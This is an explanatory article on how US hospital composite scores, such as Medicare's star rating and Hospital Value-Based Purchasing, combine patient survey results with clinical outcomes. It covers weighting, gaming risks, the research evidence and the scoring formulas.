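# Composite performance scores that pair patient experience with clinical outcomes

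## What a composite score is and why patient experience was paired with outcomes

A composite score is a single number or grade that summarizes several measures of performance. American health-care payers and regulators use composites to grade hospitals and insurers, and several of the largest programs combine patients' answers to a standard survey about their care with outcomes such as deaths, infections and readmissions. Some composites are published, such as the rating of one to five stars that Medicare, the federal insurance program for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people, shows for most hospitals on its website. Others affect payment. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, explains in *Hospital Value-Based Purchasing Program* that it withholds part of each participating hospital's payments and redistributes the money by score.

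Baptist Medical Center Beaches, in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, is hard to grade with a single score because it has high patient ratings and a high heart attack death rate. It is on the trade publication Becker's list *765 hospitals patients would highly recommend* (2026), which includes hospitals with five stars for patient recommendation, based on surveys from July 2024 to June 2025. Becker's *20 hospitals with the lowest, highest heart attack death rates* lists its 30-day death rate for heart attack patients as 16.5%, the tenth-highest in the country. The lowest was 7.7%, at NYU Langone in New York.

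This doesn't show that the hospital is dangerous. The deaths occurred between July 2020 and June 2023, so the two lists cover different years. Heart attack is one condition among many, and Becker's gives no margin of error. *Baptist Beaches is one of only 12 hospitals in the country*, an announcement by the hospital's owner, Baptist Health, reports fifteen consecutive "A" grades for safety from the Leapfrog Group, a nonprofit that rates hospitals. If CMS averaged everything into one grade, the heart attack figure would barely affect it, but if CMS let that figure cap the grade, luck in a modest number of cases might decide it.

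USA Today's *Deaths plague even top hospitals* (2011) analyzed Medicare data on more than 4,600 hospitals and found over 120 that patients rated highly but that had high death rates for heart attack, heart failure or pneumonia. U.S. Pharmacist's *Disparity Between Quality Perception and Outcomes at Top Hospitals* (2011) reports that a hospital counted as highly rated if two-thirds of its patients recommended it or gave it a 9 or 10 out of 10. The count shows that high ratings and high death rates can occur together, but showing that patients are generally wrong would require the death rates of all the highly rated hospitals. A later study reported in The Hospitalist found the lowest average death rate, 9.8%, at hospitals with five stars for patient experience.

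Hospitals that patients rate poorly can also have low death rates. Patients at Maimonides Medical Center in Brooklyn thought it dirty and noisy, but NEJM CardioExchange's *USA Today Finds Disparity Between Hospital Performance and Public Perception* (2011) reports lower death rates there than nationally for heart attack (11.2% against 15.9%), heart failure (7.3% against 11.3%), and pneumonia (6.8% against 11.9%). It was one of 13 hospitals with below-average death rates for all three conditions.

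### Building a composite

Medicare used to publish its hospital measures only one by one, on a site called Hospital Compare. According to KevinMD's *What is a 5 star hospital* (2015), a consumer might need hours to work out from the data which hospitals were good at what. A composite score does this work in advance, and building one requires a series of choices.

The builder of a composite score first chooses the measures, usually from those hospitals already report. The builder then puts them on a common scale, because a death rate (lower is better) cannot simply be added to a share of satisfied patients (higher is better). One method takes each hospital's distance from the national average, divides it by the typical spread among hospitals, and flips the sign for deaths. Another awards points between a floor and a target: with a floor of 70 and a target of 90, a hospital at 85 earns three-quarters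 of the points. Next, the builder groups related measures into domains, such as safety, and averages within each one, so that a topic with fifteen measures does not automatically outweigh a topic with three. Each domain gets a weight, and the weighted sum is the composite. The builder can publish that number or convert it to a grade.

According to Advisory Board's *How did your hospital fare?* (2026), CMS used 52 measures in five domains for the 2026 federal star rating. Mortality, safety of care, readmission and patient experience count for 22% each, and timely and effective care counts for 12%. If a hospital has no measures in a domain, CMS spreads that domain's weight over the others in proportion. For a hospital with no mortality measures, patient experience therefore counts for 28% of the rating (22 out of the remaining 78).

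Such gaps are common at small hospitals. *The Controversy Over Hospital Ratings Rages On* (Ryan, 2017) describes Lakeland Community, a 59-bed hospital in Haleyville, Alabama, that got five stars in the first round of ratings in 2016, the same as the Mayo Clinic. Lakeland's patients rated it above average, but CMS had no data for some of its measures, and *U.S. News & World Report* scored its heart failure care below average. In that round, a hospital's rating could be based on as few as nine measures or as many as 64.

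The weights in a composite score can't be derived from the data, so they reflect somebody's judgment about what matters, or a compromise between several people's judgments. The star rating gives 66% to mortality, safety and readmission together. Forbes, which grades hospitals on 56 CMS measures, gives 55% to its outcomes group, according to Becker's *9 takeaways from 3,700+ ranked hospitals* (2026).

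### Weights, compensation and gates

The nominal weight of a domain is the share of the composite that the rules assign to it:

If patient experience has a nominal weight of 25% and a hospital scores 80 on it, the domain adds 0.25 × 80 = 20 points to the composite.

The effective weight is how much the domain actually moves the final ranking, and that depends on how widely hospitals' scores vary:

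Safety and experience each have a weight of 50%. Hospitals typically score 20 points above or below the average on safety and 5 points above or below it on experience, so safety changes the composite by about 10 points and experience by about 2.5.

A common way to express this is as a share of the variation in final scores. If the two domains in the example vary independently, safety accounts for 94% of the variation and experience for 6%, although the rulebook weights them equally. When domains rise and fall together, the shares are harder to calculate because each domain carries some of the other's influence. The shares depend largely on how the builder scales the results. Dividing every result by its spread makes the domains roughly even, while awarding points between a floor and a target can leave them very uneven. A reader who sees only the published percentages can't tell how uneven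 they are.

Compensation means that a good result in one domain makes up for a bad one in another. Any weighted average allows it:

Hospital X scores 30 on mortality and 90 on experience, so with equal weights its composite is 60. Hospital Y scores 60 on both, and its composite is also 60.

Whether allowing this trade-off is a defect depends on what the grade is for. Someone comparing hospitals for a routine knee operation may accept a slightly lower score on one measure for a slightly higher score on another, but few people would accept a mortality score of 30 in exchange for better scores elsewhere.

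A gate is a rule that limits the final score when one domain is poor, however good the others are:

If a rule caps the composite score at 50 for any hospital with a mortality score below 40, Hospital X drops from 60 to 50 and Hospital Y stays at 60.

A gate also creates a sudden jump in the composite at its threshold. Under the same rule, a hospital with 39 on mortality and 90 on experience gets 50, and one with 41 and 90 gets 65.5. If the mortality score can vary by a few points from year to year by chance, then chance alone can move the composite by about 15 points. A geometric mean (the square root of the two scores multiplied together) avoids this jump and would give Hospital X about 52 and leave Hospital Y at 60, but it is harder to explain to a hospital board.

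### What the patient survey asks

The patient experience score for hospitals comes from the Hospital Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems (HCAHPS), the national survey of discharged hospital patients. According to The Hospitalist, the survey goes to a random sample of adults between 48 hours and six weeks after they leave. The sample includes adults of all ages, regardless of insurer, but excludes patients who died in the hospital, so the score omits the experience of patients with the worst outcome.

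The questions concern things a patient can observe. For its payment program CMS groups them into topics, and CMS's *HCAHPS and Hospital VBP* (2024) lists the eight that counted through fiscal year 2026:

- how well nurses communicated
- how well doctors communicated
- how responsive the staff were
- whether staff explained medicines
- the information patients got at discharge
- the transition to care after the hospital
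- cleanliness and quiet, which count as one topic
- an overall rating of the hospital

Each has equal weight. Because CMS has revised the survey, only six topics count in fiscal years 2027 to 2029, with staff responsiveness and care transition left out. Nine will count in fiscal year 2030.

Most of the questions ask how often something happened, and the patient picks never, sometimes, usually or always. A "top-box" answer is the most positive one, which is "always" for these questions and 9 or 10 on the overall rating, which runs from 0 to 10. A hospital's score is the percentage of its patients who gave the top-box answer. If 70 patients in 100 say nurses always listened, the hospital scores 70 whether the other 30 say "usually" or "never". CMS also publishes the percentage of most negative answers, but the payment program uses the top-box score.

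The scores covered 4,304 hospitals in October 2025, and CMS adjusts them for survey mode and patient mix (CMS, 2025). People tend to answer a telephone interviewer differently from a paper form, and some groups of patients give higher ratings than others wherever they are treated. Without the adjustment, a hospital could look better or worse because of who its patients are.

### The case for pairing

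Harlan Krumholz, a Yale cardiologist who helped revise Medicare's hospital rating method, told USA Today in 2011 that patients "can judge how it feels to be in the hospital". They are badly placed to judge much of the rest of their care. A patient under anaesthetic does not know whether the surgical team counted the sponges, and one who goes home feeling well does not know that a different drug would have halved the risk of a second heart attack. A hospital that focuses only on patient approval can neglect these parts of care for years before its survey scores fall.

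A hospital that focuses only on clinical measures can have excellent infection rates while its staff fail to answer call buttons. Jha (2008) argues in *Patients' Perception of Hospital Care in the US* that patient experience matters in its own right, citing the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, which considers patient-centred care a key element of a high-quality health system. On that view, patient survey results belong in a composite score even if they don't help predict deaths.

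*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, a 1991 paper by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, sets out the general form of the problem. In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can pay only for results it can measure. In earlier models of incentive pay, which had one task, the main drawback of a bonus was that luck made the worker's income risky. With several tasks, a bonus for the well-measured task also gives the worker a reason to take time away from the badly measured one. In one of their examples, teachers paid by test scores have reason to spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

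When the worker does not mind risk and the employer can measure only task A, the best bonus for an hour of A is the value of that hour minus the value of the work on task B that it displaces. If an hour on A is worth $100 to the employer, an hour on B is worth $120, and each extra hour on A displaces half an hour of B, the best bonus is $100 − 0.5 × $120 = $40. If each hour on A displaces a full hour of B, the result is −$20, and the employer does better with a flat salary, even though it can measure A perfectly.

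One argument for including a patient survey is that it lets a payer reward staff for taking time to explain things at the bedside as well as for infection control. But a token weight on the survey would change little, because when two tasks compete for the same hours and staff have no preference between them, staff put their effort into whichever earns more per hour.

The argument assumes that the tasks compete. But a nurse who takes time to explain a patient's pills may also notice that a dose is wrong. When tasks complement each other like this, the displaced hours in the formula become negative, the best bonus on A rises above $100, and paying for one task improves the other. Hospital work presumably includes both competing and complementary tasks, but their proportions are not part of the model.

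### How pairing can fail

The worker in Holmström and Milgrom's model is honest, and infections really do fall, but something else suffers. Gaming, by contrast, means raising a measured score without improving what the score is meant to measure, as when a hospital coaches patients to tick "always" without changing the nursing.

Supporters of pairing hope it makes gaming harder, because a trick that raises one score will often lower another. For example, a hospital might please patients by letting them stay in bed after surgery when they should be up and walking. Its survey scores would improve, but its patients would be more likely to develop a blood clot or be readmitted, and the composite counts those outcomes too.

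Pairing the two domains only partly protects against hospitals that raise patient experience scores by giving worse care. If a hospital gains 12 points on patient experience and loses 8 on clinical outcomes, and the two domains have equal weight, its composite score still rises. The score would fall if the clinical domain had more than 1.5 times the weight of patient experience. A gate, or minimum clinical score, would also deter the hospital, but only if its clinical score was low enough that losing 8 points would put it below the minimum.

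Pairing offers no defence against tricks that improve one score without worsening the other. A hospital can coach patients on the survey without changing its death rate. It can then work on its mortality score separately, for instance by recording patients as sicker on arrival than they were, so that the deaths look less surprising after risk adjustment. An outsider would naturally take the agreement between the two scores as confirmation that the hospital is good, so in this case pairing has made things slightly worse.

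Some harms are not measured in any domain. Janis Orlowski of the Association of American Medical Colleges, which lobbied against the first star ratings, told Ryan that a hospital could improve its score by not serving people who are poor or whose cases are complex. This was an interested party's prediction about incentives, and she gave no example of a hospital doing it. But patients a hospital never admits are not counted in its survey or its death rate, so the composite could not reveal the practice if it happened.

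The measures also leave out some kinds of care, such as mental health care. Mayo Clinic's *30-Day Mortality Rates in Hospital Scoring* examined a random sample of 50 hospitals from the top fifth of the star rating's mortality domain and found that 17 had a higher 30-day death rate among mental health patients than the national average. If the mortality domain carried no information about mental health care, about half would be expected to do worse than average, so it probably carried some. Still, a patient who chose one of these hospitals for psychiatric care because of its mortality score would have had about a one in three chance of picking one that did worse than average.

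## Whether patients' ratings track clinical results

How far a clinical domain restrains a hospital that chases patient ratings depends on how closely the two move together. Suppose a payer scores both on a scale where 0 is the average hospital and 1 is one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) above it, and gives each half the weight. Take the hospitals that score 1 on patient experience:

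- If ratings and clinical results correlate at 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, these hospitals average 0.9 on clinical results and 0.95 on the composite. The composite ranks hospitals much as the survey alone would, so the clinical domain adds little restraint.
- If the correlation is 0, they average 0 on clinical results and 0.5 on the composite. Clinical results are now separate information, and a bad one can offset a good survey.
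- If the correlation is −0.5, they average −0.5 on clinical results and 0.25 on the composite. Here the weights decide who wins: hospitals that patients like come out above average only if the survey counts for more than a third.

These correlations describe hospitals as they are, but a payer wants to know what happens when hospitals try to raise their ratings. Hiring more nurses might improve both ratings and clinical results. However, a correlation measured before payment depended on ratings could shrink once hospitals have a reason to coach patients on the survey.

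Studies that compare hospitals bear most directly on a composite score, because payers grade hospitals. Studies that compare patients help show whether pleasing a patient can harm that patient. The two kinds of study can give opposite results. For example, well-staffed hospitals could have happier patients and fewer deaths, even if the patients within each hospital who got the drug they asked for were happier but had worse outcomes.

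### Comparing hospitals

Jha and colleagues used the first national HCAHPS results, from July 2006 to June 2007, to compare patient ratings with clinical care at 2,429 hospitals. They ranked the hospitals by the share of patients who gave a 9 or 10 out of 10, and judged clinical care by 24 measures of whether staff took recommended steps for heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia and surgery patients. Hospitals in the top quarter for ratings took the recommended steps for heart attack patients 95.8% of the time, against 93.1% in the bottom quarter. The figures for pneumonia were 90.5% and 88.6%. The figures for preventing surgical complications were 85.7% and 82.8%, after adjustment for size, region and other hospital characteristics.

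All the gaps are in the same direction, but they are small and concern what staff did, not whether patients survived. The true gaps may be slightly larger, because 40% of hospitals reported no survey data that year and those hospitals did worse on the clinical measures (85.9% against 88.5%). Nurse staffing is a plausible common cause of patients' ratings and clinical results. In the quarter of hospitals with the most nurses for their patient load, 65.9% of patients gave a 9 or 10, compared with 60.5% in the quarter with the fewest.

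Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the association between patient satisfaction and hospital quality*, compared HCAHPS scores with Leapfrog's safety grades at 1,390 hospitals, using data from 2023. Average scores, on a scale of 1 to 5, fell with each step down in grade:

| Leapfrog grade | Hospitals | Overall rating | Nurse communication | Would recommend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
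| A | 407 | 3.34 | 3.52 | 3.79 |
| B | 312 | 3.12 | 3.32 | 3.54 |
| C | 573 | 2.77 | 3.05 | 3.13 |
| D | 91 | 2.20 | 2.47 | 2.53 |
| F | 7 | 1.57 | 2.14 | 1.86 |

The F row is based on seven hospitals, but the decline from A to D is steady. Kang and colleagues then put all the survey topics and hospital size into one model. A hospital one point higher on nurse communication had 54% higher odds of an A (with a margin of error from 11% to 113%), as did a hospital one point higher on patients' willingness to recommend it. But a hospital one point higher on doctor communication had 25% lower odds. The researchers warn against concluding that good communication by doctors makes a hospital less safe. The survey topics overlap so heavily that the model can't cleanly separate their effects, which can reverse the direction of an estimated association.

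A bigger problem is that Leapfrog builds its grade partly from HCAHPS. Its 2023 scoring method counted five of the survey's topics, including communication with nurses and with doctors, alongside infections, surgical complications and safety practices. Some of the decline in the table therefore results from this overlap, which Kang and colleagues do not list among the study's limitations. They also report controlling for differences between states in a note under the main model, but write in the discussion that they did not. This matters because the average survey rating was 2.57 stars across 106 hospitals in Florida and 3.42 across 52 in Ohio.

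A safety grade can also fail to reflect deaths. Baptist Medical Center Beaches has five stars from patients and a run of A grades, but a high heart attack death rate. Hospitals like it would strengthen the correlation in this study.

*Association of patient experience and the quality of hospital care* (Abdalla, Pavlova and Groot, 2023) compared patients' ratings with separate clinical outcomes, including deaths, at 17 hospitals in Saudi Arabia over 13 quarters. Hospitals with better ratings had fewer urinary infections from catheters (a correlation of −0.39), fewer readmissions (−0.33) and fewer bloodstream and surgical infections (both about −0.30). The correlation with deaths was −0.07, indistinguishable from zero. The 221 observations are repeated measurements of the same 17 hospitals, so the effective sample is smaller than 221. Ratings also rose and readmissions fell over the period,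 so part of the correlation between them may be coincidental.

If the Saudi figures are roughly right, a hospital one standard deviation above average on ratings would be only 0.3 or 0.4 standard deviations better than average on infections. An infection measure would therefore add mostly new information to a composite, and a mortality measure would add almost entirely new information. The American evidence suggests that ratings track deaths a little better than this. In the study that The Hospitalist reported, hospitals with five stars for patient experience had the lowest average death rate.

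Reviews disagree about how consistently patients' ratings track clinical results. *A systematic review of evidence on the links between patient experience* (Doyle, Lennox and Bell, 2013) covered 55 studies and reported positive associations across many diseases, settings and study designs, though with less evidence on adverse events and the technical quality of care. *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality* (Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues, 2014) reached a similar conclusion. Several of its authors helped develop the family of surveys that includes HCAHPS.

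King, Ainley and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence on the links between patient experience and safety*, looked only at safety and were more cautious. Of the 30 studies they found from 2000 to 2023, seven reported a consistent positive link, six reported none, and 17 had mixed results. They rated the certainty of the evidence as very low, and none of the studies was a randomized trial. The researchers work at Picker Institute Europe, which runs patient surveys, so a clear positive link would have suited them better.

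None of the 30 studies in this review linked worse patient experience to better safety, so there is little sign of the direct conflict in which a composite's result would depend entirely on its weights. All six studies that found no link used a measure of overall satisfaction, while two of the seven with a consistent link used answers about information and communication. Specific questions might therefore be better indicators of safety than a general rating. But in this tally small and large studies count equally, and a small study can easily miss a real link.

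Hospitals with higher patient ratings can also have lower spending. According to *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings*, Tsai and colleagues found that Medicare paid $2,698 less per patient over the 30 days around major surgery at hospitals with higher survey scores. Most of the saving came from lower spending on care after discharge and from fewer readmissions. A hospital that avoids complications and explains what to do at home could plausibly save money and please patients.

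### Comparing patients

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012), the best-known evidence against patient ratings, followed individual people using a national household survey of 51,946 American adults from 2000 to 2007. In the first year, participants reported how often their doctors listened, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them, and rated their care from 0 to 10. The researchers sorted them into quarters by these answers and examined their use of care in the following year. They also had death records up to the end of 2006 for 36,428 participants.

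After adjustment for age, income, insurance, illness and earlier use of care, the most satisfied quarter of patients spent 8.8% more on health care than the least satisfied quarter, and 9.1% more on prescription drugs. They had 12% higher odds of a hospital stay and slightly lower odds of an emergency visit. Their death rate was 26% higher, with a confidence interval of 5% to 53%.

Fenton and colleagues suggest that doctors give satisfied patients more discretionary care, meaning tests and treatments with little benefit and some risk. They cite earlier research in which patients were more satisfied when doctors granted their requests, and in which doctors whose pay depended more on satisfaction were more likely to order advanced scans for new back pain. But their study did not measure discretionary care. Nor did the risk of death rise steadily with satisfaction. Death rates in the second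 and third quarters of patients were 8% and 2% higher than in the least satisfied quarter, differences well within what chance could produce. The spending gap also depends on the statistical adjustments. Before adjustment, spending averaged $4,729 in the most satisfied quarter and $4,646 in the least satisfied, a difference of under 2%.

Illness could explain why the most satisfied patients died at higher rates, since sick people see their doctors more and may come to depend on them and like them. Fenton and colleagues partly answered this objection. The most satisfied patients reported better health on average, and the gap in death rates grew to 44% when the researchers excluded people who had poor health and three or more chronic diseases.

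Xu, Buta and colleagues (2015), in *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient‐Reported Care Experiences and Mortality*, used the same survey but separated deaths that medical care can often prevent from those it can't. Higher satisfaction was associated with higher mortality from causes that care can't prevent, but not significantly with preventable deaths. This fits unmeasured illness better than harm from doctors. The evidence isn't decisive, because a real link is harder to detect among the smaller number of preventable deaths, and a death after a needless procedure might not be counted as preventable. Xu and colleagues also found that over half of respondents moved to a different satisfaction quartile within a year, so a single survey is a weak guide to years of care. Of the five questions, only the one about time spent with the patient was significantly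 associated with death, and doctors presumably spend more time with patients who are seriously ill.

Much of the original team tried again with more data. Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues (2019), in *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample*, used 92,952 adults from the same household survey, from 2000 to 2015, and counted only deaths within the two years of each person's participation. They added adjustments in stages. The figures are odds of death relative to the least satisfied quarter, so 1.00 means no difference:

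| Adjustment | Second quarter | Third quarter | Most satisfied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age, sex, income and other background | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| The same, plus self-reported health | 1.28 | 1.43 | 1.57 |
| The same, plus smoking, chronic illness and use of care | 1.29 | 1.46 | 1.59 |

Jerant and colleagues argue that adjusting for health should weaken the link if hidden illness explained it. Instead, the link appeared only after that adjustment, which counts against the simplest version of the objection.

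But the health measures in the second row are people's own reports, and some people may rate everything generously. Suppose two people both call their health "good", but one is a generous rater whose true health is somewhat worse than that. She also gives her doctor high marks. Among people with the same self-reported health, satisfied patients would then be more likely to die, even if their doctors did nothing wrong. Fenton and colleagues had already acknowledged that some people may be easier to satisfy. The link also held only in women, a result that Jerant and colleagues had not predicted and call speculative.

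The overtreatment explanation also has a problem. *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings* compared groups of patients by how much unnecessary care their primary care doctors gave them, and the groups that received more did not rate their care meaningfully higher. The clearest difference was in ratings of whether appointments ran on time, which were 0.45 points lower out of 10 in the groups that received the most unnecessary care. Jerant and colleagues point instead to their earlier finding that patients were less satisfied when a clinician turned down a request. Both results could be true, because a patient may not notice a needless blood test that the doctor ordered unprompted but will remember being refused something she came for.

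Spending, at least, does seem to rise with satisfaction among individuals. *Patient-Reported Outcomes and Total Health Care Expenditure in Prediction of Patient Satisfaction* reports the same pattern among 10,157 adults from the same household survey in 2010 and 2011. This doesn't contradict the surgical savings, which come from comparing hospitals treating similar patients over 30 days. Someone who uses more care in a year has more contact with doctors and may like them better as a result.

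The main limit of these patient-level studies for hospital composites is that patients rated doctors in general over a year, mostly for care outside hospitals. The studies therefore can't show whether hospitals with high HCAHPS scores have more deaths. Their value is in the proposed mechanism, that doctors give in to requests to protect their ratings. Many doctors believed that hospital payment was already causing this with opioids.

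### The pain questions

The original HCAHPS survey asked patients who had needed pain medicine how often their pain was well controlled and how often staff did everything they could to help with it. Harvard Gazette's *In survey, patients give some high, some low marks to hospitals* (2008) listed pain management among the areas with substantial room for improvement. Jha told The Harvard Crimson (2008) that on pain "we should be at 95 percent". When CMS began adjusting hospital payments by score in fiscal year 2013, pain was one of the survey topics that counted.

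As opioid addiction and overdose deaths rose, doctors objected that Medicare was paying hospitals to hand out pills. In April 2016 Physicians for Responsible Opioid Prescribing, an advocacy group, petitioned CMS to remove the pain questions from its hospital patient survey. Little money depended directly on those questions, which were worth about 2.5 of the 100 points in a hospital's score in fiscal year 2017. Some employers also tied doctors' own pay to satisfaction scores, which could add to the pressure on them.

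CMS proposed the change in July 2016 and made it final that November. From fiscal year 2018, which began in October 2017, pain no longer counted toward payment. CMS said in the rule that it knew of no scientific study showing that the pain questions led to more opioid prescribing. It acted as a precaution because doctors and others had reported feeling pressure to prescribe, and it still considered pain control a proper part of hospital care. The questions stayed in the survey until CMS replaced them, for patients discharged from January 2018, with questions about whether staff had talked with patients about their pain and how to treat it. After Congress restricted such questions in an opioid law of October 2018, CMS dropped those too, starting with patients discharged in October 2019.

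Studies of the link give some support to CMS's doubts. In *JAMA* in 2017, Jay Lee and colleagues at the University of Michigan found no correlation between opioid prescribing after surgery and HCAHPS pain scores among 31,481 patients at 47 Michigan hospitals. In *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2016, Anupam Jena and colleagues examined about 624,000 hospital stays by Medicare patients who had not recently filled an opioid prescription. About 15% of the stays led to a new opioid prescription within a week of discharge, and the rate was slightly higher at hospitals where more patients said their pain was always well controlled.

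The 2008 data may explain why opioids raised patients' ratings so little. Jha and colleagues found that a hospital's score for pain control correlated at 0.84 with its score for communication with nurses, the highest correlation between any two topics in the survey. Patients may have based their ratings of pain control more on whether someone came when they were in pain and took them seriously than on which drug they got.

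These studies test whether prescribing more opioids goes with better scores. That doesn't settle the complaint that doctors prescribed more because they believed it would raise scores, which could happen even if the belief was wrong. Testing this would require comparing prescribing under stronger and weaker pressure from the survey, for instance before and after the change, and separating the change's effect from everything else that was reducing opioid prescribing by then.

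Pairing gave no protection in this case, because no outcome in the composite measured opioid harm. In fiscal year 2017 the other measures covered deaths within 30 days of admission for heart attack, heart failure or pneumonia; infections caught in the hospital; a bundle of complications such as pressure sores and surgical blood clots; a few recommended steps such as flu vaccination; and Medicare spending up to 30 days after discharge. An overdose soon after discharge might have affected the score indirectly, through the cost of a readmission or the death of a pneumonia patient. Addiction that developed over the following months would not have affected any domain. Jena and colleagues found that, among patients they could follow who filled a new prescription, around four in ten were still filling opioid prescriptions at least 90 days after discharge.

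## Hospital Value-Based Purchasing: how the score is built

Hospital Value-Based Purchasing, which once counted the pain questions, is still the main way the patient survey affects what Medicare pays a hospital. Congress created the program in the Affordable Care Act of 2010, and it began to change payments in October 2012. CMS combines each hospital's survey answers, deaths, infections and costs into a Total Performance Score from 0 to 100, then moves money from hospitals with low scores to hospitals with high ones.

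### Where the money comes from

Medicare pays most hospitals a fixed price for each stay, based mainly on the patient's diagnosis and treatment. CMS holds back a share of that base price from every participating hospital. *Adjustments to the Base Operating DRG Payment Amounts* (eCFR) sets the share, which rose in steps from 1% in fiscal year 2013 to 2% in fiscal year 2017 and has stayed there. The holdback doesn't apply to extra payments, such as those for teaching or for unusually expensive cases.

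For fiscal year 2027, which began on October 1, 2026, the pool is about $1.9 billion from 2,448 hospitals, or roughly $780,000 each. Those figures come from HFMA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Medicare Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), a summary of the year's final rule by an association of health-care finance staff. CMS pays the whole pool back out by this formula:

Incentive payment = amount withheld × (Total Performance Score ÷ 100) × slope

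CMS sets one national slope so that the payments add up to the pool. The slope equals 100 divided by the average hospital score, with the average weighted by Medicare payments. A hospital with that average score gets back what it put in.

California Hospital Association's *VBP Impact Analysis* (2026) estimates the slope for fiscal year 2027 at 3.5432, which puts the break-even score at about 28. (CMS plans to publish the actual figure in fall 2026.) With that slope, a hospital with $50 million a year in base payments, and so $1 million withheld, would end up as follows:

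| Total Performance Score | Paid back | Net result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $0 | −$1,000,000 |
| 20 | $709,000 | −$291,000 |
| 28 | $992,000 | −$8,000 |
| 40 | $1,417,000 | +$417,000 |
| 60 | $2,126,000 | +$1,126,000 |

Each point on the score is worth about $35,000 to this hospital. The break-even score is only 28 out of 100 because an ordinary hospital earns few points. Most points go only to hospitals that beat the national median or improve on their own past results.

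The payment adjustments are small. In fiscal year 2016, when CMS withheld 1.75%, the best hospital gained slightly more than 3% and the worst lost the full 1.75%, according to the American Hospital Association's *CMS posts final hospital VBP program adjustment factors FY 2016* (2015). For fiscal year 2027, HFMA reports an estimate, based on the previous year's scores, that 51.7% of hospitals will gain and that the average hospital will gain 0.132%. The program only redistributes money, but the average can be positive because it counts every hospital equally. Smaller hospitals presumably do a little better than large ones.

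From fiscal year 2026 onwards, the formula in the regulation divides the score by 110. CMS had planned to add up to 10 bonus points for hospitals that did well while treating many low-income patients, but dropped the plan in 2025 before it took effect. The divisor left over from that plan does not affect payments, because a 10% higher slope cancels it out.

Some hospitals are outside the program, including small rural "critical access" hospitals and Maryland's hospitals, which have their own program. CMS also excludes any hospital that inspectors cited at least three times in the scoring period for putting patients in "immediate jeopardy". *FY 2027 Baseline Measures Report Overview* (Gugliuzza, 2025), a training presentation for hospitals, explains that an excluded hospital can't earn a bonus but also has no money withheld. Exclusion removes a hospital from the program rather than lowering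 its score. A hospital heading for a score of 10 would save money by being excluded, although such citations can also lead to the much greater loss of its Medicare contract.

### The four domains

Each domain counts for 25% of the score in fiscal year 2027:

- Patient experience, which CMS now calls "person and community engagement", consists of six HCAHPS topics.
- Clinical outcomes consists of deaths within 30 days among patients with heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, chronic lung disease or bypass surgery, plus complications after hip and knee replacement.
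- Safety consists of five infection measures and one measure of whether staff gave the recommended treatment for severe sepsis.
- Efficiency consists of one measure, Medicare's spending per patient around a hospital stay.

A hospital needs at least 100 completed surveys to get a patient experience score, and usually 25 cases for each of the other measures. It must have scores in three of the four domains to take part. If one is missing, CMS spreads its weight over the other three, so patient experience, when scored, counts for a third.

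The measures in a domain share its weight. Spending is the only measure in its domain and has 25% of the total score, while heart attack deaths, one of six measures in their domain, have about 4.2%. Scores on a single measure also tend to vary more between hospitals than an average of six, because good and bad results partly cancel in an average. If all measures were independent and had the same spread, a domain with one measure would vary about 2.4 times (the square root of 6) as much as a domain with six. Real measures aren't independent, so the true ratio is probably smaller, but this is still a reason to expect spending's effective weight to be higher than its nominal 25%.

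Medicare also ties payment to quality through two other programs. One cuts payments by up to 3% for readmissions, which is why the law keeps readmissions out of the composite. The other takes 1% from the quarter of hospitals with the worst rates of hospital-acquired harm, and uses the same five infection measures as the safety domain. Neither program includes patient experience. A hospital with the worst possible results everywhere would lose about 6% of its payments across all three programs, and the survey would account for about half a percentage point. A hospital that considered all its Medicare penalties together would therefore have much less reason to chase survey scores than one that considered only the survey's 25% weight in the composite.

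The domains also cover different periods. For fiscal year 2027, CMS uses surveys from patients discharged in 2025, but deaths from July 2022 to June 2025. The full effect of better nursing on a hospital's survey score reaches its payments about two years later, while the full effect of a lower death rate takes longer.

### Scoring one survey topic

CMS compares a hospital's result on each measure with two national standards. The achievement threshold is the median hospital's result in an earlier baseline year, and the benchmark is the average among the top tenth of hospitals in that year. (For spending, CMS takes both from the scoring year itself.) A hospital that reaches the benchmark gets 10 points, one below the threshold gets 0, and the rest get 1 to 9 by this formula, which CMS rounds to a whole number:

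Achievement points = 9 × (rate − threshold) ÷ (benchmark − threshold) + 0.5

MHA's *Value Based Purchasing (VBP) Overview*, a reference guide for hospitals, lists the standards for fiscal year 2027. For communication with nurses, the threshold is 77.32% and the benchmark 86.30%. Suppose 81% of a hospital's patients gave the top answer:

9 × (81 − 77.32) ÷ (86.30 − 77.32) + 0.5 = 4.19, which rounds to 4 points.

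The standards change each year. For fiscal year 2026 they were 76.41% and 85.57%, and the same 81% earned 5 points. A hospital whose rate stays the same can earn fewer points when other hospitals improve.

CMS also awards points for improvement, by comparing the hospital with its own rate in the baseline year:

Improvement points = 10 × (rate − own baseline rate) ÷ (benchmark − own baseline rate) − 0.5

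The improvement score can't exceed 9, and the hospital keeps the higher of its two scores. If the hospital at 81% was at 72% in the baseline year, its improvement score is 10 × 9 ÷ 14.30 − 0.5 = 5.79, which rounds to 6 and replaces its achievement score of 4. The California Hospital Association's guide prints the achievement threshold in the improvement formula where the hospital's own rate belongs, apparently by mistake.

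Improvement points give weak hospitals an incentive to improve. A hospital that rises from 70% to 76% is still below the median, but earns 3 points, the same as one that stays at 80%. However, the final score mixes current performance with improvement, and a patient who wants to know which hospital is better now can't separate the two. This may be a reasonable tradeoff for a payer that wants every hospital to improve.

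The clinical measures work the same way, with the threshold at the median. CMS turns death rates into survival rates so that higher is better. For heart attack, the threshold is 87.78% survival and the benchmark is 89.31%, which correspond to death rates of 12.2% and 10.7%. A hospital where 12.3% of heart attack patients die gets no achievement points, and neither does one where 16.5% die, the rate at Baptist Medical Center Beaches between 2020 and 2023.

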